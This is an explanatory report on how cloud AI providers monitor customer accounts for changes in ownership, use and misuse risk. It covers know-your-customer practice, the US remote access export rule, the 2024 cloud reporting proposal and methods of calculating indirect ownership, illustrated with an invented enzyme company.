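# Monitoring Cloud AI Accounts for Changes in Ownership, Use and Risk of Malicious Use

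## Cloud AI accounts and what their providers can see

A cloud AI account is an ongoing business arrangement that lets a customer use another company's AI computing power. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents the computers themselves, including the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and puts its own software on them. With a hosted-model account, the customer sends requests to a model that someone else runs and has no control over the chips. Large data centers cost so much to build that even leading AI developers have relied on cloud providers, with OpenAI using Microsoft and Anthropic using Amazon and Google. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) puts the world market for cloud infrastructure at roughly $180 billion, with about two-thirds held by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google.

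Providers often check little about a customer at sign-up. When the US Commerce Department asked the industry about its practices, commenters replied that providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, but normally require an email address and a means of payment, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. Even a thorough check describes the customer only as it was that day. The account may stay open for years, during which the customer can get new owners, lose its passwords or take up different work. How much of this a provider could notice depends on its records, which vary with the kind of account.

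### Five kinds of account

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed six commercial providers for *Governing Through the Cloud* and reviewed the privacy policies of large and small firms to find out what data they hold. Providers already collect names, billing addresses, card details, log-in times, device identifiers and IP addresses. Customers can fake much of that, but they can hardly fake the billing records, because the provider itself records which machines it assigned to the account and for how many hours. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours gives chip-hours, the basic measure of how much a customer has used. Providers also track power draw and the traffic between machines to keep their data centers running properly, and some record how busy each chip is. They do not normally collect the customer's code, data or training settings.

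| Kind of account | Identity, payment, log-ins | Amount of use | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare machine | Yes | Chip-hours, power, network traffic; often chip readings | No |
| Virtual machine with AI chips | Yes | Chip-hours, power, network traffic; often chip readings | No |
| Managed training service | Yes | The same, job by job | Normally no |
| Hosted-model account | Yes | Number and length of requests | Prompts and outputs pass through; storage varies |
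| Reseller account | The reseller's only | Totals for everything the reseller buys | As for the service it resells |

A "bare metal" machine is a whole physical computer rented to one customer. Oracle's *Cloud Compute FAQ* promises that such a machine runs only the software the customer chooses, and none of Oracle's. The provider can still measure the power the machine draws and the traffic it sends over the provider's network, and some firms measure far more. CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips, tells customers in *More visibility, fewer issues* that its dashboards give them the same performance, server, storage and network readings that its own staff have. Its *Hardware observability* says that Nvidia's chip-monitoring tool comes pre-installed on all servers and that CoreWeave collects more than 200 million readings a second across its customers. A provider with data like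 this can tell, for example, that 500 chips ran at full capacity for three weeks. The readings may also give it some idea of what sort of job the chips were running, but they don't include the customer's model or data.

Cloud providers run software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. In principle, whoever controls that software could look inside them. AWS says it designed its systems so that no employee, however senior, has any way to log in to the host computers, read a virtual machine's memory or open a customer's stored data. The commercial motive is obvious, since customers keep valuable secrets on these machines. But a provider with this design cannot look inside a job it has doubts about, so it has to ask the customer.

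A managed training service handles some of the work of setting up the machines, starting a training job and restarting it when hardware fails. Because the provider's own software launches the job, the provider knows when it began and how many chips it occupies. On a bare machine, the provider would have to infer this from the machine's readings.

With hosted-model accounts, by contrast, the provider runs the chips and the customer sends text, which passes through the provider's systems on its way to the model. The provider's policy determines how much of that text it keeps, and the policy can differ between models within one service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes the terms for Bedrock, through which AWS sells access to models from several developers. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for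 some corporate customers. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the traffic that an automatic filter flags. AWS's *Data retention* also describes a mode in which AWS writes no prompts or outputs to lasting storage.

Two companies may be involved in a hosted-model account, one that runs the service and knows who pays, and one that built the model and knows best how people might misuse it. They may not share what they see with each other. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 came to Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to agree to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days. By November, AWS was telling customers that the retained text stays with AWS and does not go to the model's developer.

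A reseller buys cloud capacity or model access and sells it to its own customers. The provider has a contract with the reseller, and the name, payment card and monthly total on the account are the reseller's. The end users can change every week without any change to the provider's customer records, and the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that foreign resellers might not track who those users are.

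### What a bank does with an account

The terms for checking on customers come from banking. When a bakery opens a business account, the bank asks for its registration papers, proof of who runs it, and the identity of its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, even if the business is in someone else's name. These checks are called know your customer, or KYC. Once the account is open, the bank keeps checking whether the money going through it still looks like a bakery's, which is called ongoing monitoring.

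Suppose the bakery, which takes in about $10,000 a month, receives $400,000 from an unknown company abroad. The bank's written procedure lists a payment of that size as a trigger for review, so a member of staff opens the file, asks for the contract behind the payment and may also look into the sender. The payment may have an innocent explanation, such as the sale of the bakery's building. This is an enhanced review, in which people examine one account closely, using more evidence than the routine checks do. Heim and colleagues note that financial firms may even commission intelligence reports on the beneficial owners of their riskiest customers. A bank that works this way is also "risk-based" if it spends the most effort where the likely harm is greatest, giving a firm that wires cash across borders far more attention than a pensioner's savings account.

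Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, write that US law requires banks to identify each customer and its beneficial owners, assess the risk, examine higher-risk customers more closely, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to the government. They give an estimate of $40.7 billion for the cost of financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022.

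The comparison between banks and cloud providers is useful but loose. A bank sees how much money moved and who was at the other end, and the law applies to the movement of money itself. A provider that rents out chips sees how much computing a customer uses but not what it is for. A provider that hosts a model can see what users type, if it keeps the text, but may not know who they are.

### A customer that passes every check

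Larkmoor Bio is an invented twelve-person company that designs enzymes and is wholly owned by its two founders. It applies for an IaaS account and a hosted-model account with the same provider, which checks it more carefully than most would. The provider looks at the registration papers and the founders' passports, searches the sanctions lists, confirms that the payment card belongs to the company, and asks what the computing is for. Larkmoor writes "protein modeling" on the form, and everything on the form is true. For a year, Larkmoor rents one eight-chip server for about 200 hours a month, or about 1,600 chip-hours, and its scientists use the hosted model to summarize papers and write code.

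Then a holding company buys out the founders. The scientists stay, the account is charged to the same card, and they log in from the same office on the same laptops, so nothing changes in the provider's systems. But the provider has never checked the name of the person who now decides what Larkmoor works on, and if the holding company belongs to a barred organization, the provider is serving a customer it would have turned away.

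Or suppose nobody buys Larkmoor, but one of its scientists publishes code online with the account's access key in it. A stranger finds the key and starts sending requests to the hosted model. The owners, the papers and the card have not changed. Any traces, such as an unfamiliar IP address or a burst of requests at four in the morning, would appear in the log-in and usage records, which did not exist when the provider did its check.

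Alternatively, the ownership and passwords may all be in order, but Larkmoor raises money and rents 2,000 chips for thirty days to train a large model on biological sequences. This uses 1.44 million chip-hours, 900 times its usual monthly total. "Protein modeling" is still a fair description of the work, but the work goes well beyond what the provider had in mind when it accepted the form.

The provider checked properly, and there was nothing to find at the time. Repeating the check a year later would reveal only the buyout, and only if the provider asked again who owns the company. It would not help detect the leaked key, because it would only confirm that the account belongs to Larkmoor. None of these changes proves wrongdoing by the customer. Drug companies buy small biotech firms all the time, and a firm that is doing well rents more chips. A change of this kind is a reason to ask a question,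 and the explanation will often be ordinary.

### Which harms need which account

Cyberattacks need the fewest cloud resources. An intruder who wants a base for sending phishing emails or controlling hacked computers can use a cheap virtual machine without AI chips. An intruder who wants AI to find software flaws or write attack code needs either an account with access to a capable hosted model or enough rented chips to run a freely downloadable one. A single server can be enough to run such a model.

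Weapons-related work is similar. Someone seeking help with a pathogen or a chemical agent would want a capable hosted model. They could also use specialized biological and chemical models, and Egan and Heim say their scheme would not catch some of these because they need so little computing power. Training a dangerous general-purpose model, by contrast, takes thousands of chips or more, connected for weeks. It therefore requires bare machines, virtual machines or a managed training service, on a scale that would almost certainly show in the billing records.

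Unlike the rest, access by barred organizations is harmful because of who the customer is. Any kind of account can provide this access, and using a reseller or a subsidiary makes it easier to hide. The main concern so far has been rented chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new remote access rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip-export controls by renting the same chips in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule took effect on November 19 and applies to customers whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of control, is headquartered in China or another listed country.

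Most cloud accounts are too small to matter at the frontier of AI. An account matters there if it has access to enough computing power or to a capable enough model. A common threshold for computing power has been a training run of 10^26 FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Heim and colleagues estimate that such a run would occupy around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, and that any one provider has few customers with access to that many. Larkmoor's big month would be about 1 percent of such a run. The 2023 executive order that set the threshold also took the type of training data into account, with a separate reporting requirement for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

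That order is no longer in force, and training compute is a flawed measure. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that it no longer determines capability at the frontier, because developers get more out of a finished model by letting it reason longer, sampling many answers or building it into an agent with tools. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model answering in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that works longer on each answer. Larkmoor's hosted-model account may therefore cost only a few hundred dollars a month and still be frontier-relevant from the first day, if the model behind it is capable enough. Such an account is also harder to monitor than one used for large training runs, because customers for those runs are few and easy to identify, while hosted models receive huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other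 programs.

### Where the idea came from

Cloud KYC began as a response to hacking. In 2020 it emerged that hackers linked to Russia had broken into US government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services, and on January 19, 2021, President Trump signed an order in response to the wider problem. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) describes foreign attackers who rent American servers, then move to new ones and destroy the evidence before investigators can obtain the records. It directs the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring IaaS providers to verify their foreign customers, both when an account opens and during "the maintenance of an existing Account". It also calls for providers to keep records, including the IP address and time of each log-in, for ongoing verification of who owns the account. The rules stalled early in the Biden administration after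 the industry objected, according to Allison and Triolo.

Egan and Heim applied the idea to AI in 2023, building on a suggestion from Microsoft. They were responding to a gap in US export controls, which restricted exports of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies legally rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment, whereas a government cannot recall an exported one. Providers also bill by the chip-hour, so they could identify the biggest users without reading anyone's code, and the burden would fall on a few customers able to bear it. Because a customer may buy more computing power after signing its contract, Egan and Heim wanted providers to monitor use continuously and look for activity that does not fit the stated purpose, such as training a model when the customer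 had mentioned only running a finished one.

A provider can record what a customer says it will do, but checking whether that is true is hard, because training a model and running one both keep a lot of chips busy. Some commenters on the government's plans doubted even the identity checks, arguing that capable attackers know how to get past them.

Officials still proposed a cloud rule in 2024 that combined identity checks with reports on large training runs. By January 2026 they had extended KYC to chip sales, with a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that makes certain exports to China conditional on the recipient's procedures for keeping out unauthorized remote users. The 2021 order was broad for its time and covered bare machines, virtual machines, managed services and resellers. But it defined an IaaS product as one on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined", which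 does not describe a service where the customer only sends prompts to someone else's model.

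## What the law asks providers to notice

The 2021 order directed the Commerce Department to write rules for cloud providers, but it placed no duty on the providers themselves. The remote access rule, an export control rule that has been binding since November 19, 2026, is the US rule that now has the greatest legal effect when a customer changes. Two older texts help in understanding it. A May 2025 policy statement gives guidance on how officials read rules that already existed. The 2024 cloud proposal would require providers to report large training runs, but it is not binding unless the department makes it final.

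### Who needs a license

Export law mostly concerns physical goods. An American firm that ships a controlled chip abroad may need a government license, and so may a foreign firm that later ships the same chip to a third country, which the regulations call a reexport. The regulations also cover a "transfer (in-country)", in which the chip stays inside one foreign country but gets a new user or use. A data center operator can therefore carry out a regulated transfer without moving the chip.

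The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), relies on all of these terms. It adds § 744.24 to the export regulations. A company now needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will be used in a data center that supplies a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. Officials decide applications case by case. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order.

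The companies in question are those headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the government's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China and Hong Kong. A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. For example, a Singapore firm with Singaporean staff and a Singaporean bank account counts if its ultimate parent is in Beijing.

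The volume becomes "significant" above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how long anyone uses them. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a week therefore exceeds the threshold, but one that rents 500 for three years does not, even though it uses nearly eighty times as much computing.

This threshold is low by the standards of frontier training. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 760 H100s more than 19 years, based on Heim and colleagues' estimate of what such a run needs. But the Bureau of Industry and Security is also worried about running finished models, which takes far fewer chips than training them. It lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers.

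Morrison Foerster explain that the total covers "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't get under the threshold simply by spreading a customer over several buildings. Two linked sites that each rent 500 H100s to the same Chinese company would count as 1,000.

It is less clear how the threshold applies when one site has several such customers. The word "aggregate" and the plural "companies" suggest that their chips are counted together. If so, ten Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each would put the operator over the threshold, even though none of them comes close to it alone. Morrison Foerster says the industry should consider commenting on the threshold and the counting method. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computers for these customers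 separate from everyone else's.

The Bureau makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. It reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But the exception makes the operator's job harder, because to rely on it the operator has to know what the chips are doing. The operator can look up a customer's parent company in company records and count the chips in its own billing records, but neither shows how the chips are used. A Chinese shopping company could use the same machines to rank products in March and train a language model in April, and an operator that rents out bare machines would not necessarily see the difference.

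The rule applies to foreign data centers. A chip that has never left the United States has not been exported, so a Chinese company's rental of machines in Virginia seems to fall outside § 744.24. Abroad, the rule applies no matter how many times a chip has been resold. Morrison Foerster notes that it applies even if the company now holding the chip had no part in the original sale, and even if the chip has been built into a foreign-made server. An operator in Malaysia that has never signed a contract with an American firm may therefore need an American license to take on a customer.

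The rule also restricts chip shipments more generally to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that the chips will end up somewhere else. This second requirement does not apply to companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, provided that the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). If an American company sold its Malaysian data center business to a local buyer, the business would therefore need licenses for chips that it could previously import without one.

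The Bureau also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under US export controls.

### When the customer changes after the chips arrive

Suppose an operator in Malaysia bought 5,000 H100s in 2025 and rents them to a German carmaker and a British game studio. In 2027 the carmaker leaves, and the operator offers 2,000 of the chips to an AI company in Shanghai. The chips stay in the same racks, but the new user is of the kind the rule covers, and 2,000 chips is well over the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security holds the data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, responsible for getting a license.

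A new contract is the easy case, because the operator can look into the customer before signing. The rule's wording also covers changes that the operator did not start. If a Shanghai company buys the British game studio, and the studio rents 1,000 chips, the data center is serving a company with an ultimate parent in China from the day the deal closes. The operator needs a license before it provides that service, but it may learn of the purchase afterwards, from a newspaper, when it is already late to apply.

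More ordinary business decisions can have the same effect. A Chinese customer with 500 H100s might add another 300. An operator might link two of its sites to balance the load between them, combining two totals that were each below the threshold into one above it. An engineer planning that link would have no reason to consider export law unless someone in the company kept a running total of the capacity rented to covered customers.

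Data centers that were already serving such customers when the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Applying by that date isn't enough. Those without a license by then must stop the service or "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat because data centers depend on regular deliveries of new chips.

The rule is "interim final", meaning it took effect before the public could comment. According to Morrison Foerster, the Bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. The deadline for operators with Chinese customers comes only about four weeks later, so they can hardly count on the rule changing before then.

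The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. This is a wider search than the license test requires. A Chinese fund with a 10 percent stake in the game studio would not normally be its ultimate parent, so the stake alone would not make a license necessary. The operator is still supposed to find out about the stake, perhaps partly because a small stake can grow.

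### What counts as knowing

The license requirement depends on "knowledge", which has a broader meaning in export law than in ordinary speech. A company counts as knowing a fact if it is sure of it or is aware of a high probability that it is true or will become true. Officials can infer this awareness from signs that the company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning others.

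Suppose an account manager at the Malaysian data center gets an email in which the game studio's finance director mentions "our new owners in Shanghai". If the manager forwards it to a superior, who replies that it would be better not to ask, the company probably has knowledge from that moment. An operator that asked the studio for its ownership papers, compared them with the public register and was deceived by a good forgery probably does not have knowledge, because it checked and had no reason to doubt what it found.

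A standard based on what a company knows can reward the company that investigates its customers least. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) warns that companies may not "self-blind" to avoid license requirements, and refers them to a separate list of red flags and checks. Because the new rule also requires due diligence, an operator that never asked a large customer who owned it would have a weak defense.

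Self-blinding is different from protecting customers' data. A provider like AWS, whose staff cannot look inside a customer's virtual machine, can still find out who the customer's parent company is and how many chips the customer rents, the two facts that matter most under the new rule. Only the exception for recommender systems depends on what the customer runs on the chips, and the provider would have to ask the customer for evidence of that.

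The policy statement, issued 18 months before the remote access rule, shows how much harder a provider's task was under the older law. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed activities that might need a license if they helped to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another listed country. These included sending chips to a foreign cloud provider that would do such training, changing the user of chips the provider already had, and any support or service by an American, even if no chips moved. In each case, the license requirement depended on knowledge that the model would serve a military-intelligence purpose or help with weapons of mass destruction.

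A provider can rarely know that, because it would have to distinguish training from other heavy use of the chips and find out what the customer, or the customer's own client, meant to do with the finished model. The 2026 rule drops both tests for large customers with a parent company in a listed country. An operator in Malaysia has to consider the parent and the number of chips, and the license requirement is the same whether the customer is training a model for the Chinese military or for a chain of dental clinics. The rule will therefore affect a good deal of harmless business, but operators can follow it.

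The older guidance still applies below the threshold. If a military research institute in China rents 200 H100s, their combined performance is under 12,000,000 TPP, but an operator that knows the institute is training a model for military intelligence may need a license under the earlier rules. The policy statement also warns that foreign companies that train such models can be added to the Entity List, the government's list of organizations that other firms cannot freely supply, even if nobody broke the export regulations.

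### Whether renting a chip was ever an export

For most of the history of cloud computing, the US government held that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reached this conclusion, which it reaffirmed in 2014. BIS also concluded that letting people abroad use software on American servers was not an export if they could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

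The reasoning behind this was sensible. When a company in Shanghai rents a server in Singapore, it receives the results of its calculations, but the server stays in Singapore. In 2009, few people would have considered this much of a loophole. It became one when the United States began restricting AI chips, because the customer mainly wanted the calculations and could get them without having the chip.

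The new rule works around the old opinions without declaring that remote access is an export. It attaches a condition to the chips, which the Bureau could always regulate, about who the data center will rent them to. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the earlier position but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it. Renting 100 chips to an ordinary Chinese business would still fall outside the new section, and it seems that remote use of most software would too.

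Lawyers dispute the government's view of what the law required before this rule. Wiley Rein says US export controls did not previously bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in restricted countries. Morrison Foerster says the Bureau makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the new rule about the legal status of earlier AI data centers that served companies from the listed countries. Suppose an operator took on a Chinese customer in 2024 because the published opinions appeared to allow it. If officials can treat that contract as a transfer that needed a license at the time, the operator may have to worry about penalties for past business as well as its February deadline.

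The government can cite the 2025 policy statement, which described a change of user as a possible transfer well before the new rule existed. But the statement tied the need for a license to military-intelligence and weapons uses, so it is weak support for the view that large Chinese rentals in general were already unlawful.

It is also unclear whose interpretation of the rule will count. The Bureau announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen the Bureau issue a rule it had not written. Operators with questions about linked data centers or recommender systems will have to ask an agency that did not draft the rule.

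### The 2024 proposal to report training runs

The remote access rule does not help with a customer from Britain or Brazil whose small project grows into a very large one. Section 7.308 of the 2024 cloud proposal was meant for such cases. It would require an American IaaS provider to report to the government when it had "knowledge", in the export-law sense, of a transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity (Department of Commerce, 2024).

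A transaction can become reportable after the original contract is agreed. Section 7.308 also covers deals that would not have led to such a model under their first terms, but now could because of "a development or update in the arrangements". In the proposal's Example 3, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign company, and the planned model is initially below the technical conditions for reporting. After training starts, changes to the procedure or new insights into what the model can do give the American company reason to believe that the model will meet those conditions, which makes the deal reportable.

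The provider would then have 15 calendar days to file a report. Suppose a British customer books 20,000 H100s for 30 days, which is about 11 percent of what a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs. On April 1, the customer asks to keep the chips for another eight months to continue the same run, which would bring the total to 10^26 FLOP. If the government set its reporting threshold at that level, the provider would have to report by April 16, long before the model was finished.

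The figure of 10^26 is only an assumption here, because the proposal contains no number. The department was to publish the technical conditions separately and could revise them as the technology changed. It defined training broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so further training of someone else's existing model might also count, even though it can take a tiny fraction of the original computing power.

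The provider would already have much of the information for the report, such as the customer's name, address, means of payment and log-in addresses. It would also have to name the ultimate beneficial owner, estimate the number of operations in the training run, and give the run's expected start and end dates and the type of chip. It would need the customer's help with other items, including how the customer protects the finished model from theft and any security incidents in the past four years that exposed a model or its code.

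This kind of reporting is easier in Example 3 because the American company trains the model itself, so it chose the procedure and can test the model during training. A company that rents out bare machines would see a longer booking or more chips, but might never learn anything about the model's abilities. The size of the job could still give it "reason to believe" something about the model, and a provider running 20,000 chips for nine months would have trouble claiming it had no such reason. With a much smaller job, the provider would have to rely on what the customer chose to tell it.

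The proposal would also give a foreign reseller 15 days to report to the American provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The two deadlines can conflict because the reseller's 15 days can start when it learns of the training run, while the provider's 30 days start with the transaction. If a reseller learned of the run 40 days after the transaction, it could still report on time, but the provider would already have missed its deadline. A provider would also have to suspend a reseller that failed to correct violations.

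Providers would face large penalties. The maximum civil fine was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A willful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison.

### Where the proposal stands

The proposal rested on two executive orders, Order 13984 of January 2021 for the identity checks and Order 14110 of October 2023 for the reports on AI training. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, but left Order 13984 in force. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a notice signed on March 24, extends for another year the emergency on which both orders relied. It still lists Order 13984 among the measures taken to address that emergency and marks Order 14110 as revoked.

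The Commerce Department could still finish the proposal's identification rules under the presidential order behind them. The order behind the reporting duty in § 7.308 is no longer in effect, so officials would need another legal basis or a new instruction from the president to revive the duty.

The Department of Commerce had not finalized either half of the proposal by March 2025, when AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, collected its copy of the text and labeled it "not yet enacted". The White House notice a year later does not mention the proposal. Little suggests that the department has moved it forward since, and the government's recent work on cloud customers has relied on export controls. Providers have no duty to report under § 7.308 unless the department issues a final rule. The text is still useful as the most detailed official attempt to define when a change in a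 customer's computing should lead to a report.

### Larkmoor under the three texts

To see the differences, suppose that Larkmoor Bio, the invented enzyme company, is British and uses H100s in an American provider's data center in Malaysia.

| Change at Larkmoor | Remote access rule (in force) | May 2025 statement (guidance) | § 7.308 (proposal only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| British owners, 2,000 chips for 30 days | No license | Not aimed at this customer | Report if the model meets the technical conditions |
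| Bought by a Shanghai company, still 8 chips | No license for Larkmoor alone | License possible if the provider knows of military-intelligence or weapons use | Report unlikely |
| Bought by a Shanghai company, then 2,000 chips | License needed before the expansion | Same as above | Report if the model meets the technical conditions |
| Stranger uses a stolen key to a hosted model | No license for use on this scale | Not aimed at theft | No report |

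The eight chips come to about 1 percent of the remote access threshold, and the 2,000 chips to more than two and a half times it. The provider would not need a license after a takeover alone or an expansion alone, but it needs one once both have happened. The two changes might come a year apart. The sales team would know about the 2,000 chips, but the person who knew about the Shanghai parent might work in another department.

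None of the rules in the three columns would lead a provider to notice a stolen key. Export controls focus on the company that gets the computing power, and a thief uses too little of it to matter. The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal don't cover accounts that only send prompts to a hosted model.

Whether § 744.24 covers large hosted-model customers is less clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote it to cover "direct or indirect access" to computing power, supplied "to or for" a listed-country company. That wording may be broad enough to include a Chinese firm that sends enough requests to keep 1,000 H100s in Malaysia busy, since the firm benefits from those chips even though it never controls them. But a hosted model usually serves many customers from the same chips, so a provider applying the threshold would have to decide how many chips to attribute to that firm.

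## Changes in who owns or controls a customer

Most sales of shares in a customer make no difference to its cloud provider. If Larkmoor's founders sold 5 percent of the company to a pension fund, they would still decide what the account is used for, but if they sold all of it to a holding company, someone else would decide. A sale becomes a material change somewhere between these two cases, when it is large enough that the provider's earlier judgement of the account may no longer hold. Officials and AI developers have set different thresholds for this, so the same sale can be material under one and not under another.

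### The tests in use

The 2024 cloud proposal, which the AGORA database lists as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), defines a beneficial owner as an individual who holds at least 25 percent of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. If five people own a company equally, none of them is a beneficial owner by shareholding, and one could sell their share to a stranger without changing that. The control test should cover whoever runs such a company, but the department did not define "substantial control."

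The remote access rule depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so Larkmoor could pass from one British family to another without changing how the rule applies. But if a parent company moved its headquarters from Singapore to Shenzhen, the rule would cover all its subsidiaries, even if no one sold any shares.

Under US sanctions law, Americans may not do business with anyone on the list of blocked persons kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). OFAC's 50 percent rule extends the ban to any company in which blocked persons together hold 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not on any list. The ban has no minimum volume, so an American provider may not rent such a company even one chip.

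On September 29, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security brought the same test into export control with the Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register (2025). Until then, restrictions on a company on the Entity List covered its foreign branches only in some cases, and covered a separately incorporated subsidiary only if officials listed it too. Listed companies could keep founding subsidiaries, and the Bureau had to keep publishing rules to add them. Under the Affiliates Rule, any foreign company in which listed companies together hold at least 50 percent faces the same restrictions as those owners, or the strictest of them if they differ. Exporters must work out the ownership themselves and are strictly liable, so an honest mistake is no defense.

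The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension through January 10, 2027. If the Bureau then lets the suspension lapse, exporters will need licenses to supply some companies that they could previously supply freely, even if those companies' ownership has not changed. Like other export controls, the rule covers chips, software and technology, so a provider that sells only remote access might often have to treat a listed owner as a warning rather than an automatic ban.

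AI developers can set stricter terms than the law requires. Anthropic already barred the use of its models from certain regions, including China, but companies from those regions kept gaining access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organization whose ownership subjects it to control from such a region, wherever it operates. That includes organizations more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer. It also worried that such customers would use its models to train their own. TRT World quoted a description of the policy as the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company.

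The ownership threshold in Anthropic's policy applies to stakes that companies hold, so a Chinese citizen who personally owned all of a Singapore start-up would not exceed it. The policy's broader wording about control might still apply.

### One purchase, two percentages

Most of these tests use the phrase "directly or indirectly", which doesn't specify how to calculate indirect ownership. Suppose company P owns 15 percent of a customer, X, and 45 percent of a fund, F, which owns another 40 percent of X. P then raises its share in F to 60 percent.

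One way to measure P's interest in X is to multiply the percentages along each chain and add the results:

- Before: 15% + (45% × 40%) = 33%
- After: 15% + (60% × 40%) = 39%

On this count P's interest has gone up by six points, which hardly seems worth a phone call. But P now owns most of F, so it can presumably decide how F votes its 40 percent of X. The other method therefore counts the whole holding of any company in which P has a majority, and nothing for a company in which it has less:

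- Before: 15% + 0% = 15%
- After: 15% + 40% = 55%

OFAC and the Affiliates Rule both count in the second way. *OFAC Calculation Indirect Ownership 50 Rule*, a guide on a sanctions-search website, calls OFAC's method "extremely idiosyncratic". In its example, a blocked person owns 10 percent of one company, which owns 80 percent of another. Multiplying the stakes gives that person 8 percent of the second company, but OFAC counts zero because 10 percent is too little for the first company's holdings to count.

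The two methods can differ far more than this. Suppose a listed company owns exactly half of a subsidiary, which owns half of another, and so on through four levels. By multiplication, it owns 6.25 percent of the company at the bottom. The Affiliates Rule treats it as owning 50 percent, so the restrictions apply to all four companies below it. If it instead owns 49 percent of each of two holding companies, and each of those owns half of X, it owns 49 percent of X by multiplication but none under the 50 percent rules.

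To compare the tests, let P be a company with its headquarters in Shanghai and let one woman, Ms. Q, own all of it.

| Test | P has 45 percent of F | P has 60 percent of F |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 cloud proposal, multiplying | Ms. Q is a beneficial owner of X (33%) | No change in status (39%) |
| 2024 cloud proposal, counting majority holdings whole | Not a beneficial owner by shareholding (15%) | New beneficial owner (55%) |
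| Remote access rule | X probably outside it | X probably inside it, as P commands 55 percent of the votes |
| OFAC's 50 percent rule, if P is a blocked person | X not blocked (15%) | X blocked (55%) |
| Affiliates Rule, if P is on the Entity List | No restriction (15%) | Restrictions apply if the suspension ends (55%) |
| Anthropic's number | Allowed either way (33% or 15%) | Allowed at 39%, not at 55% |

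The 2024 proposal does not specify which calculation a provider should use. Oddly, with multiplication, X has no new owner to report when P takes over the fund, because Ms. Q was already a beneficial owner. Under the other method, X would report her at once. Anthropic's announcement does not specify a calculation either, although its clause on control could cover the 55 percent case regardless of the calculated share.

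From July 2027, EU law will use both methods, according to Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026). A person whose holdings at every level add up to an interest of 25 percent or more is a beneficial owner. A person who controls a company with such an interest in the customer is also a beneficial owner, and a majority is enough for control. Ms. Q would qualify under the first rule before the purchase and under both rules after it.

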